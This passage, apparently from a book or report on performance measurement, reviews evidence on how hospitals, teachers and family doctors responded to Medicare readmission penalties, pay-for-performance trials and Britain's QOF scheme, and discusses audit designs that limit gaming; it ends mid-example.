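Emergency doctors often decide whether a returning patient needs a bed. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, studied 9.9 million patients and linked the readmission penalty to a 1.4 per cent decrease in readmissions among those who came back to an emergency department. The decrease was 1.2 per cent for symptoms that usually call for admission. If doctors had only been sending home patients who didn't need a bed, this second figure should have been much closer to zero.

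Treating patients without admitting them isn't necessarily worse care. Wadhera and colleagues note that patients are often more satisfied with observation than with an inpatient stay, although it can cost them more. They also cite evidence that hospitals that tend to send emergency patients home have more deaths soon afterwards. The effect on patients therefore depends on whom doctors send home, and readmission figures do not show this.

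### Recording more diagnoses

Recording more illnesses can improve a hospital's result without any change in its care, as in New York's heart surgery ratings. A hospital with 44 readmissions against an expected 40 has r = 1.1. If fuller records make its patients look 10 per cent more likely to return, the expected number rises to 44, r falls to 1 and the penalty disappears, even though the hospital still has 44 readmissions. A hospital gains only if it records more than others do, because Medicare compares it with the average.

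A hospital can't easily make its heart failure patients look sicker, because Medicare's risk adjustment takes most diagnoses from a patient's care in the previous 12 months and leaves out many that appear only in the records of the stay itself. The hospital would have to record more diagnoses before the patients were admitted for heart failure.

Recorded severity did rise sharply. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) attributed the rise, probably correctly, to a change in Medicare's electronic claims form. The old form had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and the new one had room for 25. In November 2010, 81 per cent of hospital admissions listed nine or ten. In January 2011, when Medicare encouraged hospitals to switch, only 15 per cent listed nine or ten and 70 per cent listed 11 or more, too large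 a change in two months to be explained by patients becoming sicker.

Medicare introduced the longer claim form between the announcement of the scheme in 2010 and the first penalties in 2012, which is also when adjusted readmission rates fell fastest. To remove the form's effect, Ody and colleagues used only the first nine diagnoses on every claim. The yearly fall in readmissions had sped up after the announcement by 1.04 percentage points when they used all the diagnoses and by 0.54 points when they used nine, so the new form accounted for 48 per cent of the apparent improvement. They do not regard this as gaming, since hospitals were filling in a form that Medicare had given them.

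The remaining fall was 1.35 points over 30 months, but Ody and colleagues found similar falls where the penalty did not apply. Earlier studies had reported larger falls for the three conditions than for others, partly because they compared percentage points. If readmissions drop by a tenth everywhere, a rate of 20 per cent falls by 2 points and a rate of 15 per cent falls by 1.5, so the higher rate appears to improve more. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional changes, the difference was no longer significant. They concluded that the scheme either had no effect on readmissions or reduced them across the whole hospital system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

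### How much care improved

In the published version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced different risks of a penalty and reached a more favourable conclusion. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. About half of that effect, or about a third of the total fall, came from better care, and the rest came from admitting fewer returning patients.

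Gupta predicted each hospital's risk of a penalty from its quality and patients in 2006–07, well before the scheme existed. Simply comparing penalised and unpenalised hospitals would have been misleading, because readmission rates vary by chance and a hospital whose rate was high by chance is likely to improve afterwards whatever it does. Comparing hospitals by predicted risk also removes the effect of the new claims form, provided the form affected high-risk and low-risk hospitals in the same way.

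Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that between 2016 and 2019, excess readmissions fell most at the hospitals with the largest incentives and rose at hospitals with none. An effective penalty would produce this pattern, but chance may also explain some of it, because hospitals with unusually high or low rates tend to drift back towards their usual rates.

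Ziedan and Kaestner used the shape of the penalty instead. The penalty is zero up to the average (r = 1) and then rises in a straight line. If hospitals respond to it, a graph of later readmissions against r should bend at r = 1. They found little sign of a bend and concluded that the penalty had little effect. However, this test could miss a response shared by hospitals on both sides of the average. A hospital slightly below the average might also reduce readmissions, because it could not be sure of staying below it.

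They also suggest that the penalty gave many hospitals little reason to change, since 53 per cent received one in each of the first five years. But a hospital certain to pay a penalty can still reduce the amount by preventing readmissions, so this explanation works only if managers cared more about whether they paid a penalty than about its size.

Some hospitals did get their patients more care. Gupta, David and Kim used records from a large home nursing company that depended on hospitals for referrals. The company spent about $60 more (nearly 5 per cent) on each heart failure patient for every one-standard-deviation increase in how much the referring hospital's penalty mattered to the company. Its staff did more in the first week and spent more time with patients, but these patients did not have fewer readmissions. The company's records began in 2012, so the study could not compare this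 care with care before the penalty. Even so, the result fits the trials in which follow-up care often failed to keep patients out of hospital.

### The dispute over deaths

Deaths are an important check on the readmission rate because a hospital can lower the rate by turning away patients who need to be admitted. The measure also counts a patient who goes home and dies there within 30 days as not readmitted.

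The most alarming results come from an earlier study by Wadhera and colleagues (2018), which NATAP's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) reproduces at length. The study covered 8.3 million Medicare hospital stays from 2005 to 2015, split into four periods of two and a half years. For heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of leaving hospital rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, before the scheme, then by 0.49 points after its announcement and another 0.52 after penalties began. For pneumonia patients, the corresponding increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. The rate for heart attack patients fell slightly after the announcement.

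Most of the extra deaths were among patients whom no hospital had readmitted, the group in which harm from refused admissions would appear. One of the researchers said that if the policy was responsible, it might have caused 10,000 extra deaths in five years. But the study could not establish the cause, and the result changed when the researchers counted deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital. The start of penalties then had no significant link with deaths from any of the three conditions, though the announcement was still followed by more deaths from heart failure.

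The choice matters because deaths can move from the hospital to the home. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients die in hospital and 70 of the other 950 die within 30 days of leaving, a rate of 7.4 per cent. If the hospital later lets 10 dying patients go home, 40 die in hospital and 80 of the other 960 die within 30 days of leaving, a rate of 8.3 per cent. The rate after discharge rises by almost a percentage point, although 120 people die in both cases. Wadhera and colleagues got similar results when they left out patients in hospice care, so planned deaths at home do not seem to explain the whole increase.

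Khera and colleagues looked for changes in the monthly trend in deaths after discharge, both at the announcement and at the start of penalties. For heart failure, these deaths were already rising before the scheme, and the trend did not change significantly at either point. However, this does not rule out a faster rise. The monthly increase went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement. If that change was real, it would have added about 0.18 points to the death rate by the time penalties began, with a margin of error from a small reduction to an increase of 0.45 points. For pneumonia, deaths after discharge stopped rising after the announcement, which conflicts with the 2018 result.

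Medicare's advisory commission recommended counting deaths in hospital together with deaths in the 30 days after discharge, so that earlier discharges could not affect the total. Its analysis found that risk-adjusted deaths had fallen since 2008 for all three conditions. But Khera and colleagues report that, on the combined measure, the unadjusted death rate for heart failure rose from 12.7 per cent in 2006 to 13.6 per cent in 2014. Heart failure patients may have become sicker, but recording more diagnoses per patient would also make adjusted deaths appear to fall, as it did for readmissions.

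Gupta also counted deaths in hospital, and compared hospitals with higher and lower risks of a penalty. He reported early results in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He found that heart attack deaths fell by about 0.45 percentage points within 30 days and 1.3 points within a year, with no meaningful change for heart failure or pneumonia.

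| Analysis | Deaths counted | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhera and colleagues, 2018 | Within 30 days of discharge | Periods before and after the scheme | More deaths for heart failure and pneumonia |
| The same study | Within 45 days of admission | Periods before and after the scheme | No significant rise when penalties began |
| Khera and colleagues | In hospital and after discharge, separately | Monthly trends | No significant change in the trend after discharge |
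| Medicare's advisory commission | In hospital or within 30 days of discharge | Trend since 2008 | Fewer deaths for all three conditions after risk adjustment |
| Gupta | In hospital and afterwards, up to a year | Hospitals with higher and lower penalty risk | Fewer heart attack deaths, no clear change for the others |

Comparing death rates before and after the scheme began attributes to it the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Healthier patients may have been moving to Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and payment auditors were discouraging hospitals from admitting mild cases. Either change would leave sicker patients in the data and raise their death rate. Comparing hospitals at high and low risk of penalties avoids much of this problem, but it misses any harm the scheme did equally at both.

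The results for heart attacks are fairly consistent and suggest that patients came to no harm overall. For heart failure, the studies that count deaths in hospital provide little evidence that the penalty caused a large increase in deaths, but they don't rule out a smaller one. A 2019 study by Wadhera and colleagues found no significant change in deaths after discharge between 2012 and 2015 for any of the three conditions.

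### Penalties and rule changes in 2026

*CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions* (Scheetz, 2026) reports that Medicare penalised that number of hospitals in October 2026 for the new financial year. *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) puts this at about 80 per cent of hospitals, up from 78 per cent a year earlier, and describes the increase as part of a worrying trend. The number is a poor guide to whether care is getting worse, because Medicare compares hospitals with each other. Roughly half will fall short of the benchmark for any one condition even if all of them improve, and a hospital that falls short on just one condition pays a penalty.

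Private Medicare Advantage plans may also distort how much each hospital pays in penalties. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026), in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, used the share of local patients in these plans to adjust for differences in health that Medicare's records miss. With this adjustment, the fifth of hospitals with the lowest shares would pay about $31,000 more a year on average, and the fifth with the highest would pay about $27,000 less. Across all 3,203 hospitals in the study, between $284 million and $297 million in penalties would shift between hospitals each year, more than half of the usual total.

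Medicare adopted rules in summer 2026 that will add readmissions after sepsis to the scheme, though the American Hospital Association notes that hospitals have an extra year before these affect their payments. The change may close a gap in the measure. In 2018, Wadhera and colleagues cited evidence that hospitals were increasingly recording severe pneumonia as sepsis, which could remove some of the sickest patients from the pneumonia figures.

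Medicare is also extending a broader measure called "excess days in acute care", which counts the days patients spend in emergency departments, under observation or readmitted to hospital. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, announced a version for diabetes that will affect payments from the 2029 financial year. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026), the excess-days measures will also start to include Medicare Advantage patients.

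These measures belong to a separate programme that cuts payments to hospitals for failing to report data, not for bad results. They could therefore serve as a rough audit test of the readmission rate. If a hospital moves returning patients from inpatient beds to observation, its readmission rate will fall, but these measures will still count those patients' days in hospital as acute care.

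## Pay for performance for teachers and doctors

The readmission penalty takes money from a hospital, and the doctors and nurses who treat its patients may never notice. Pay for performance instead uses a formula to tie the income of a teacher, or of a doctor's own practice, to an indicator. Researchers have tested it on teachers in several randomised trials, and the results range from large gains to no effect. The biggest scheme for doctors covered nearly every family practice in Britain at once, so the evidence on its effects is less clear.

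### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 rural Kenyan primary schools with below-average results. In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. They went to every upper-grade teacher in the schools with the highest or most improved average scores on the district's exams, and 24 of the 50 schools could win.

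The charity tried to stop schools from leaving weak pupils out. It counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave absent pupils a score of 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than they could expect from guessing.

By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools, mostly because more pupils sat the exams. The average exam score was 38, so each extra pupil who sat the exams added about 25 points to the formula, or roughly two standard deviations, even without learning anything more. The share of pupils who sat the exams rose by 7 percentage points, which contributed 0.07 × 2.06 = 0.14 standard deviations. The 59 per cent who sat them also scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher, which contributed 0.59 × 0.136 = 0.08.

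Even the smaller part probably did not reflect learning alone. The charity also gave pupils its own exam, with no prizes attached and mostly written-answer questions. The effect on that exam was close to zero, although the estimates were too imprecise to prove that the effects on the two exams differed. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice than on written-answer questions, and head teachers reported more test preparation sessions. Teachers, who missed about a fifth of school days, came to work no more often than before and set no more homework.

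The gain on the formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended. Exam scores were still about 0.08 standard deviations higher, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that pupils kept all of the gain or none of it.

### Test bonuses in India and Nashville

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman ran a similar trial in government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where bonuses depended on pupils' progress in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. As in Kenya, teachers held more preparation sessions but were absent just as often. But their pupils also did better on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects that earned no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues point out that some of these questions were multiple choice, so test-taking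 skills might have helped too.

The gains grew with time. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, found that pupils whose teachers could earn individual bonuses throughout all five years of primary school were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language. The mathematics gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. These pupils were also well ahead in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Bonuses shared among all of a school's teachers had smaller effects.

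American teachers were offered far more money and did not respond. Sawchuk (2010), in *Merit Pay Found to Have Little Effect on Achievement*, reports that nearly 300 middle school mathematics teachers in Nashville volunteered for a three-year trial. A lottery made about half of them eligible for bonuses of $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000 a year. Teachers earned a bonus if their pupils made progress that only the top 20, 10 or 5 per cent of the district's teachers had achieved in the past. Because these standards were fixed, teachers did not compete with each other.

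Springer, Ballou and colleagues (2012), in *Final Report*, found that performance pay had no overall effect on test scores. Fifth-grade pupils gained in the second and third years, but the advantage disappeared by the end of sixth grade. Fifth-grade teachers were more likely to teach the same pupils several subjects, so the gains may have come from taking time from other lessons for mathematics, or from knowing their pupils better.

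The bonus standards seem to have been within reach of many teachers. About half of those who missed a bonus would have met the lowest standard if their pupils had answered two or three more of about 55 questions correctly. Most teachers said they were already teaching as well as they could and would change nothing. They also didn't accept that the winners were better teachers. Those who missed a bonus reported trying at least as hard the next year as those who won, so there was little sign that losing had discouraged them.

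Half of the teachers left before the trial ended, which weakens it, though Springer and colleagues found no sign that this biased the overall result. Every school in the trial was also already under pressure from the No Child Left Behind Act, and scores were rising in both groups. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding a large bonus to existing pressure, and it provides little evidence about what bonuses would do where teachers had faced none.

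Vanderbilt University's *Team incentives alone do not boost student performance* (2013) describes another American trial, in which paying teams did not improve pupils' results in any subject in either of its two years.

### Paying teachers to turn up

If teachers often miss school, an employer can pay for attendance instead of test scores. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, tested this in remote villages in Rajasthan, India, where the charity Seva Mandir ran single-teacher schools. A school closed when its teacher was absent, which happened on 44 per cent of days.

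Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each picture with a time the teacher could not alter. A day counted only if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. A teacher who worked 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, the same as the flat salary in the 56 comparison schools.

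Researchers also made surprise visits about once a month, which did not affect pay. Over 30 months they found teachers absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others. The visits also checked the cameras' reliability. Of the 1,337 days with both kinds of record, only 54 (4 per cent) had valid photographs even though the teacher was missing in the middle of the day. More often, on 13 per cent of the days, the visitor found the school open but the photographs did not qualify.

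When visitors found a school open, its teacher was as likely to be teaching in the camera schools as in the comparison schools, so there was no sign that teachers came to school and then taught less. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests that did not affect anyone's pay. They were also more likely to move later to ordinary primary schools, which required them to pass a test.

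Teachers earned extra pay only if they worked more than 10 days in a month. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st could not pass 10 days that month, so the remaining days earned nothing extra. Such teachers became more likely to work as soon as the new month began, while those who had already passed 10 days showed no such jump. This suggests that attendance depended on the pay and not only on the monitoring. However, no school had cameras without the pay rule, so the trial could not directly separate the two effects.

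The effect was still there in 2006–07, when attendance was 72 per cent in the camera schools and 61 per cent in the others. These teachers had short contracts and no strong union, which made the scheme much easier to introduce than it would be in a government school.

### Who applies for the job

Trials with existing teachers measure the effect of bonuses on effort but miss any effect on who applies for the job. In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in Rwanda by randomising twice. Some areas advertised teaching jobs with performance pay, based partly on how pupils ranked against similar pupils, and others advertised a fixed wage. After the new teachers had started, the researchers unexpectedly reassigned the contracts school by school, so some who had applied for a fixed wage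 got performance pay and vice versa.

Comparing teachers who had answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts shows the effect on effort, which was 0.16 standard deviations of pupil learning by the second year. Adding the effect of who applied raised the total to 0.20. Recruits who had applied for performance pay gave away less in a game meant to measure their commitment to pupils, roughly as Le Grand would have feared, but their pupils learned at least as much.

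### Points for family doctors

The British points scheme of 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), at first determined about a quarter of family practices' income. Practices earn points for such things as controlling patients' blood pressure. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the formula for each indicator as

points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) / (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

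A practice below the lower threshold gets nothing, and one above the upper threshold gets the maximum. Between the two, each extra patient adds the same amount, so the reward does not jump at any point.

One indicator for high blood pressure is worth up to 38 points and has thresholds of 40 and 85 per cent. If a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and 67 of them meet the standard, it earns (67 − 40) / (85 − 40) × 38 = 22.8 points.

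Practices may also exclude patients from the calculation, such as when the treatment is unsuitable, the patient has declined it, or the patient has not responded to at least two invitations. Without such a rule, doctors would lose money by respecting a refusal or by sparing a dying patient a pointless test. But every exclusion improves the practice's result, because the rule removes only patients who have not met the standard. A patient who meets it counts as a success even if the practice has recorded a reason to exclude them.

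If the practice in the example excludes 10 of its 33 unsuccessful patients, its rate becomes 67 out of 90, or 74.4 per cent, and it earns 29.1 points. To earn as much without excluding anyone, it would have to bring seven or eight more patients up to the standard. Because of the upper threshold, a practice that excludes 10 patients gets all 38 points once 77 of the original 100 meet the standard, and earns nothing more for any further patients who do. *Mind the gap* (2008) argued that, once practices have excluded unsuitable patients, there is no reason to set the upper threshold below 100 per cent.

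### How far doctors abused exclusions

Practices excluded few patients under the rule. *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* covered 8,229 English practices in 2008–09 and reported that the median practice excluded 2.7 per cent of patients overall, and 0.44 per cent because they had declined care.

Tim Doran and colleagues looked for abuse in the scheme's early years. They concluded that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). They estimated that all exclusions, proper and improper, cost about 1.5 per cent of what the scheme paid out.

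In a 2010 study of Scottish practices, however, Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma found that exclusion rates varied between practices, and within the same practice, in ways that suggested gaming. The number of patients whom practices recorded as having each disease, which also affects the calculation, varied in ways that suggested gaming too. The two studies can be reconciled, since doctors may well have excluded more patients when it paid while still excluding few overall.

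Practices may have excluded few patients partly because the targets were easy. English practices earned over 90 per cent of the available points on average in the first year, so most had little to gain from excluding more people. Low exclusion rates do not rule out other kinds of gaming. For example, a doctor could tick the box for smoking advice after barely mentioning the subject.

### Care without a reward

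In a 2011 study of 148 practices, Doran and colleagues compared 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones. Care had been improving before the scheme. In the scheme's first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 rewarded activities, then levelled off. The unrewarded activities showed no overall change at first, but by 2006–07 they had fallen below the level expected from earlier trends. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when tasks compete for time, but the study relied on practices' records and so missed any care that doctors gave but did not record.

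The same difficulty affects the evidence on what happens when a reward ends. Minchin and colleagues (2018) used records from over 2,800 practices to follow 12 indicators that England stopped rewarding in 2014. Performance on all 12 fell in the first year, while performance on six indicators that were still rewarded hardly changed. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, but thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by only 12.

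Laboratory results usually enter the record automatically, but advice appears only if somebody types it in. Much of the fall in recorded advice could therefore reflect staff recording less of the advice they gave, and some of the original advice may have been minimal. Changes in recording are less likely to explain the fall in tests. An earlier study by Kontopantelis and colleagues (2014) found that performance stayed fairly stable after the scheme dropped other indicators, but some of the care those indicators measured still counted indirectly towards the remaining rewards.

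None of this shows whether money had displaced doctors' motivation, because care may have dropped from the level it reached when doctors were rewarded for it without falling below its level before 2004.

### The scheme in 2026

QOF is now a much smaller part of practices' income. England's version has 582 points in 2026/27, 437 for clinical care and 145 for public health. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, values 18 new points at around £25 million. At that rate the whole scheme is worth roughly £800 million. That is about 6 per cent of the total for general practice contracts, which the BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27* gives as nearly £13.9 billion.

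The BMA, the doctors' union, says in *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) that NHS England imposed this year's changes to the framework after the union's committee of English family doctors rejected the contract. The changes include new indicators for obesity, heart failure and diabetes.

Some changes reduce discretion. The main blood pressure indicators now automatically exclude patients with moderate or severe frailty, so doctors no longer decide whether to exclude them. NHS England has also changed the rules for the register of patients with chronic lung disease because practices may have been recording too many or too few patients. Practices must keep an auditable reason for each exclusion, and officials may inspect a sample of records, but practices do not routinely have to send in evidence.

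For the first time, practices can also earn points for improvement, on three childhood vaccination indicators. For one of them, the usual thresholds are 86 and 96 per cent, so a practice that rose from 50 to 60 per cent used to earn nothing. It now earns 5 of the 18 points. Improvements of less than 5 percentage points do not count, so a practice that goes from 82 to 86 per cent still earns nothing by either method.

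The baseline is each practice's average for the two years before the change, so practices can't make this year's target easier by holding back now. If NHS England kept updating the baseline, it would create the ratchet problem that Weitzman described.

### Why the results differed

Performance pay has small effects on average, though the schemes differ widely. *Teacher Merit Pay*, a 2021 review by Pham, Nguyen and Springer, combined 37 studies, most of them American, and found that performance pay raised test scores by about 0.04 standard deviations. In health care, Mendelson and colleagues (2017) reviewed 69 studies and found weak evidence that performance pay improved what doctors did over the first two or three years, and no consistent improvement in patients' health.

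| Scheme | Reward | Who measured | Easiest ways to raise the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, exam prizes | 21–43% of a month's pay | District examiners | Get more pupils to sit the exam, coach them | Gains mostly confined to the prize formula |
| India, test bonuses | About 3% of a year's pay on average | Outside testers | Coach pupils | Gains that reached unrewarded subjects |
| Nashville | Up to $15,000 a year | State test | Coach pupils, seek easier classes | No overall gain |
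| India, cameras | Up to half of normal pay at risk | Sealed cameras | Come to school | Absence halved, pupils learned more |
| Rwanda | 15% of a year's pay for the top fifth | Outside testers and observers | Coach pupils, prepare for observers | Gains in learning |
| British family doctors | About a quarter of income at first | The practices themselves | Exclude patients, tick boxes | Quick early gains, unrewarded care fell behind |

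The size of the reward explains little of this. The Kenyan prizes were worth about 2 to 4 per cent of a year's pay, similar to the average bonus in Andhra Pradesh, while Nashville offered teachers the largest sums and achieved the least. It also did not always matter who kept the records. British doctors measured their own performance, with a lot of money at stake, but seem to have excluded few patients improperly.

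Room for improvement matters more, but it isn't enough. Nashville's teachers thought they had no room to improve. Kenya's teachers missed a fifth of their working days, so they had plenty, yet prizes for exam results did not improve their attendance. They could raise their chances of a prize with less effort by getting pupils to sit the exam and holding a few extra preparation sessions. Seva Mandir's teachers had no such shortcut, because the photographs had to be five hours apart and show a class of children. Once a teacher had travelled to school and stayed that long, teaching the class took little extra effort.

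## Design features that limited gaming

Seva Mandir used photographs to record teachers' attendance, but most services can't photograph what they pay for. They can try to limit gaming by changing who measures performance, how often they check the figures, how much staff know about the measure in advance, and how the reward depends on it. Researchers have tested some of these changes in randomised trials, but others exist only as proposals or mathematical models.

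### Independent measurement

Staff have less opportunity to falsify a number if someone else records it. New York and Indonesia reduced cheating by taking exam marking away from schools. But outside recorders may want to please the organisation they measure, especially if it chooses and pays them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy for unreliable audits in Gujarat, India. From 1996 a court required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. The rules stopped an auditor from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could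 strike off auditors who cheated. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

The trial covered 473 plants. In 2009 and 2010 about half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
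- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules, where 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Such false readings were 80 per cent less common under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

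About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because the estimate drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings.

The first three changes began together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, and reported pollution at these plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

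Automating the recording of results can also limit gaming. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied Chinese cities that automated their air monitoring on different days. Reported levels of PM10, a form of airborne dust, rose by 35 per cent immediately after automation and stayed higher, though real pollution should not jump on the day a city changes its equipment. They also found that under-reporting had been worse in poorer and more polluted cities, which differences between the old and new instruments would not easily explain. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the old figures had probably misled them about the risk.

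Automation did not end the manipulation. City governments still ran the stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. Officials in Xi'an were caught stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms and paid the running costs itself.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, cities began buying other goods and services from the firms assigned to monitor their pollution. The chance that a city had given its assigned firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which depended partly on environmental results. After these contracts, the monitoring stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. Fisman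 and colleagues estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of any improvement from the reform.

Paying monitors centrally is therefore not enough if they can earn money from the measured organisation in other ways. The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for plants and auditors to develop such ties. China's experience also shows the value of an audit test. The satellites were less precise than the ground stations, but neither the cities nor the firms could alter the satellite readings.

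### Random audits

If staff have to keep their own records, their employer can check a random sample. Suppose that gaming earns someone a gain of g. With probability p the employer detects it, takes back the gain and imposes a further penalty of F. On average the person makes

(1 − p) × g − p × F

Gaming stops paying when this is negative, which means that

F > g × (1 − p) / p

The table applies this to a £1,000 bonus.

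| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | For a £1,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain | £99,000 |
| 5% | 19 times the gain | £19,000 |
| 20% | 4 times the gain | £4,000 |
| 50% | The gain itself | £1,000 |

Few public employers could fine someone £19,000 over a £1,000 bonus. Dismissal might cost an employee more than that, but only if employers use it, and Chicago's schools had hardly ever disciplined anyone for cheating.

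The chance of detection is lower than the share of records that auditors check, because auditors miss some false records. If they check 20 per cent of records but recognise only half of the false ones they see, the chance of detection is 10 per cent, and the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain to deter falsification. An employer can raise the chance of detection without more checks by concentrating on suspicious records, as Chicago did in its 2002 retest. It can also reduce the gain from falsifying a record. A cut-off makes this gain large for anyone just short of it, because one altered record can earn the whole reward.

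Auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly even in the first year, when they faced no stated penalty for inaccurate readings. One likely reason is that random assignment and central payment had reduced what they could gain by favoring a plant. Duflo and colleagues argue that repeated readings would have been a weak deterrent on their own, since an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted more business. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This is consistent with the idea that a well-paid job deters gaming only if people think they might lose it.

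Large penalties are hard on people who make honest mistakes. If auditors check 5 per cent of staff and mistake an innocent error for gaming in one check out of ten, one honest employee in 200 would face the £19,000 penalty. Audits also do little about legal gaming. A hospital that treats a returning patient under observation instead of readmitting them has kept accurate records, so an auditor would find nothing to correct.

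Auditors also need a reason to look for gaming. Bevan and Hood recall that Soviet supervisors wanted the same good figures as the factories they supervised, so they tolerated or even encouraged manipulation. They proposed a new approach to auditing performance data in British public services, similar to the independent "Office of Performance Data" that the American scholar Robert Behn suggested.

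Bevan and Hood also proposed that inspectors make random visits and talk to staff. They note that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia almost always get a useful tip-off from an employee during a visit. A visit to the Bristol heart unit might have revealed the problem there, because it distressed the staff. Bevan and Hood did not test these proposals.

### Unpredictable measures

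Staff can't easily aim at a measure if they don't know its details. Bevan and Hood suggested that governments explain in advance how they will assess a service, but reveal some specifics only afterwards. They compared this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or exactly what speed will trigger them. A health ministry could, for example, publish a list of 50 waiting-time measures and draw the five that count by lottery at the end of the year.

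Keeping the threshold for an investigation secret can limit gaming. Statistical monitoring of deaths among family doctors' patients would, on past data, have identified Harold Shipman as early as 1988. But if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his killings below it.

Keeping test topics secret weakens the incentive to teach each tested topic, a drawback that the American economist Edward Lazear analysed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Suppose a subject has 100 topics, a test covers ten of them, and a teacher earns £100 for each tested topic that the pupils master. If the teacher knows the ten topics in advance, each is worth £100 and the other 90 are worth nothing. If the teacher doesn't know them, every topic is worth £10 on average.

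Whether to announce a test's content in advance depends on how hard the topics are to teach. Suppose the test covers ten topics out of 100. If each topic takes £5 worth of effort to teach, a surprise test gives the teacher a reason to teach all 100, while an announced test gives a reason to teach only the ten. If each takes £20 worth, the teacher has no reason to teach anything for a surprise test, but still has reason to teach the ten announced topics. Announcing the content is therefore better when the reward is small or learning is difficult. Lazear applied the same reasoning to speeding. When the police have very few patrols, hiding them may deter nobody, but announcing their location at least slows traffic there.

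*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a different benefit of vagueness. In its model, a worker has two tasks and knows better than the employer which is easier. For example, a hospital might have ten spare hours of management time each week. Each hour would earn 1.1 points if managers spent it on waiting times and 1 point if they spent it on infections.

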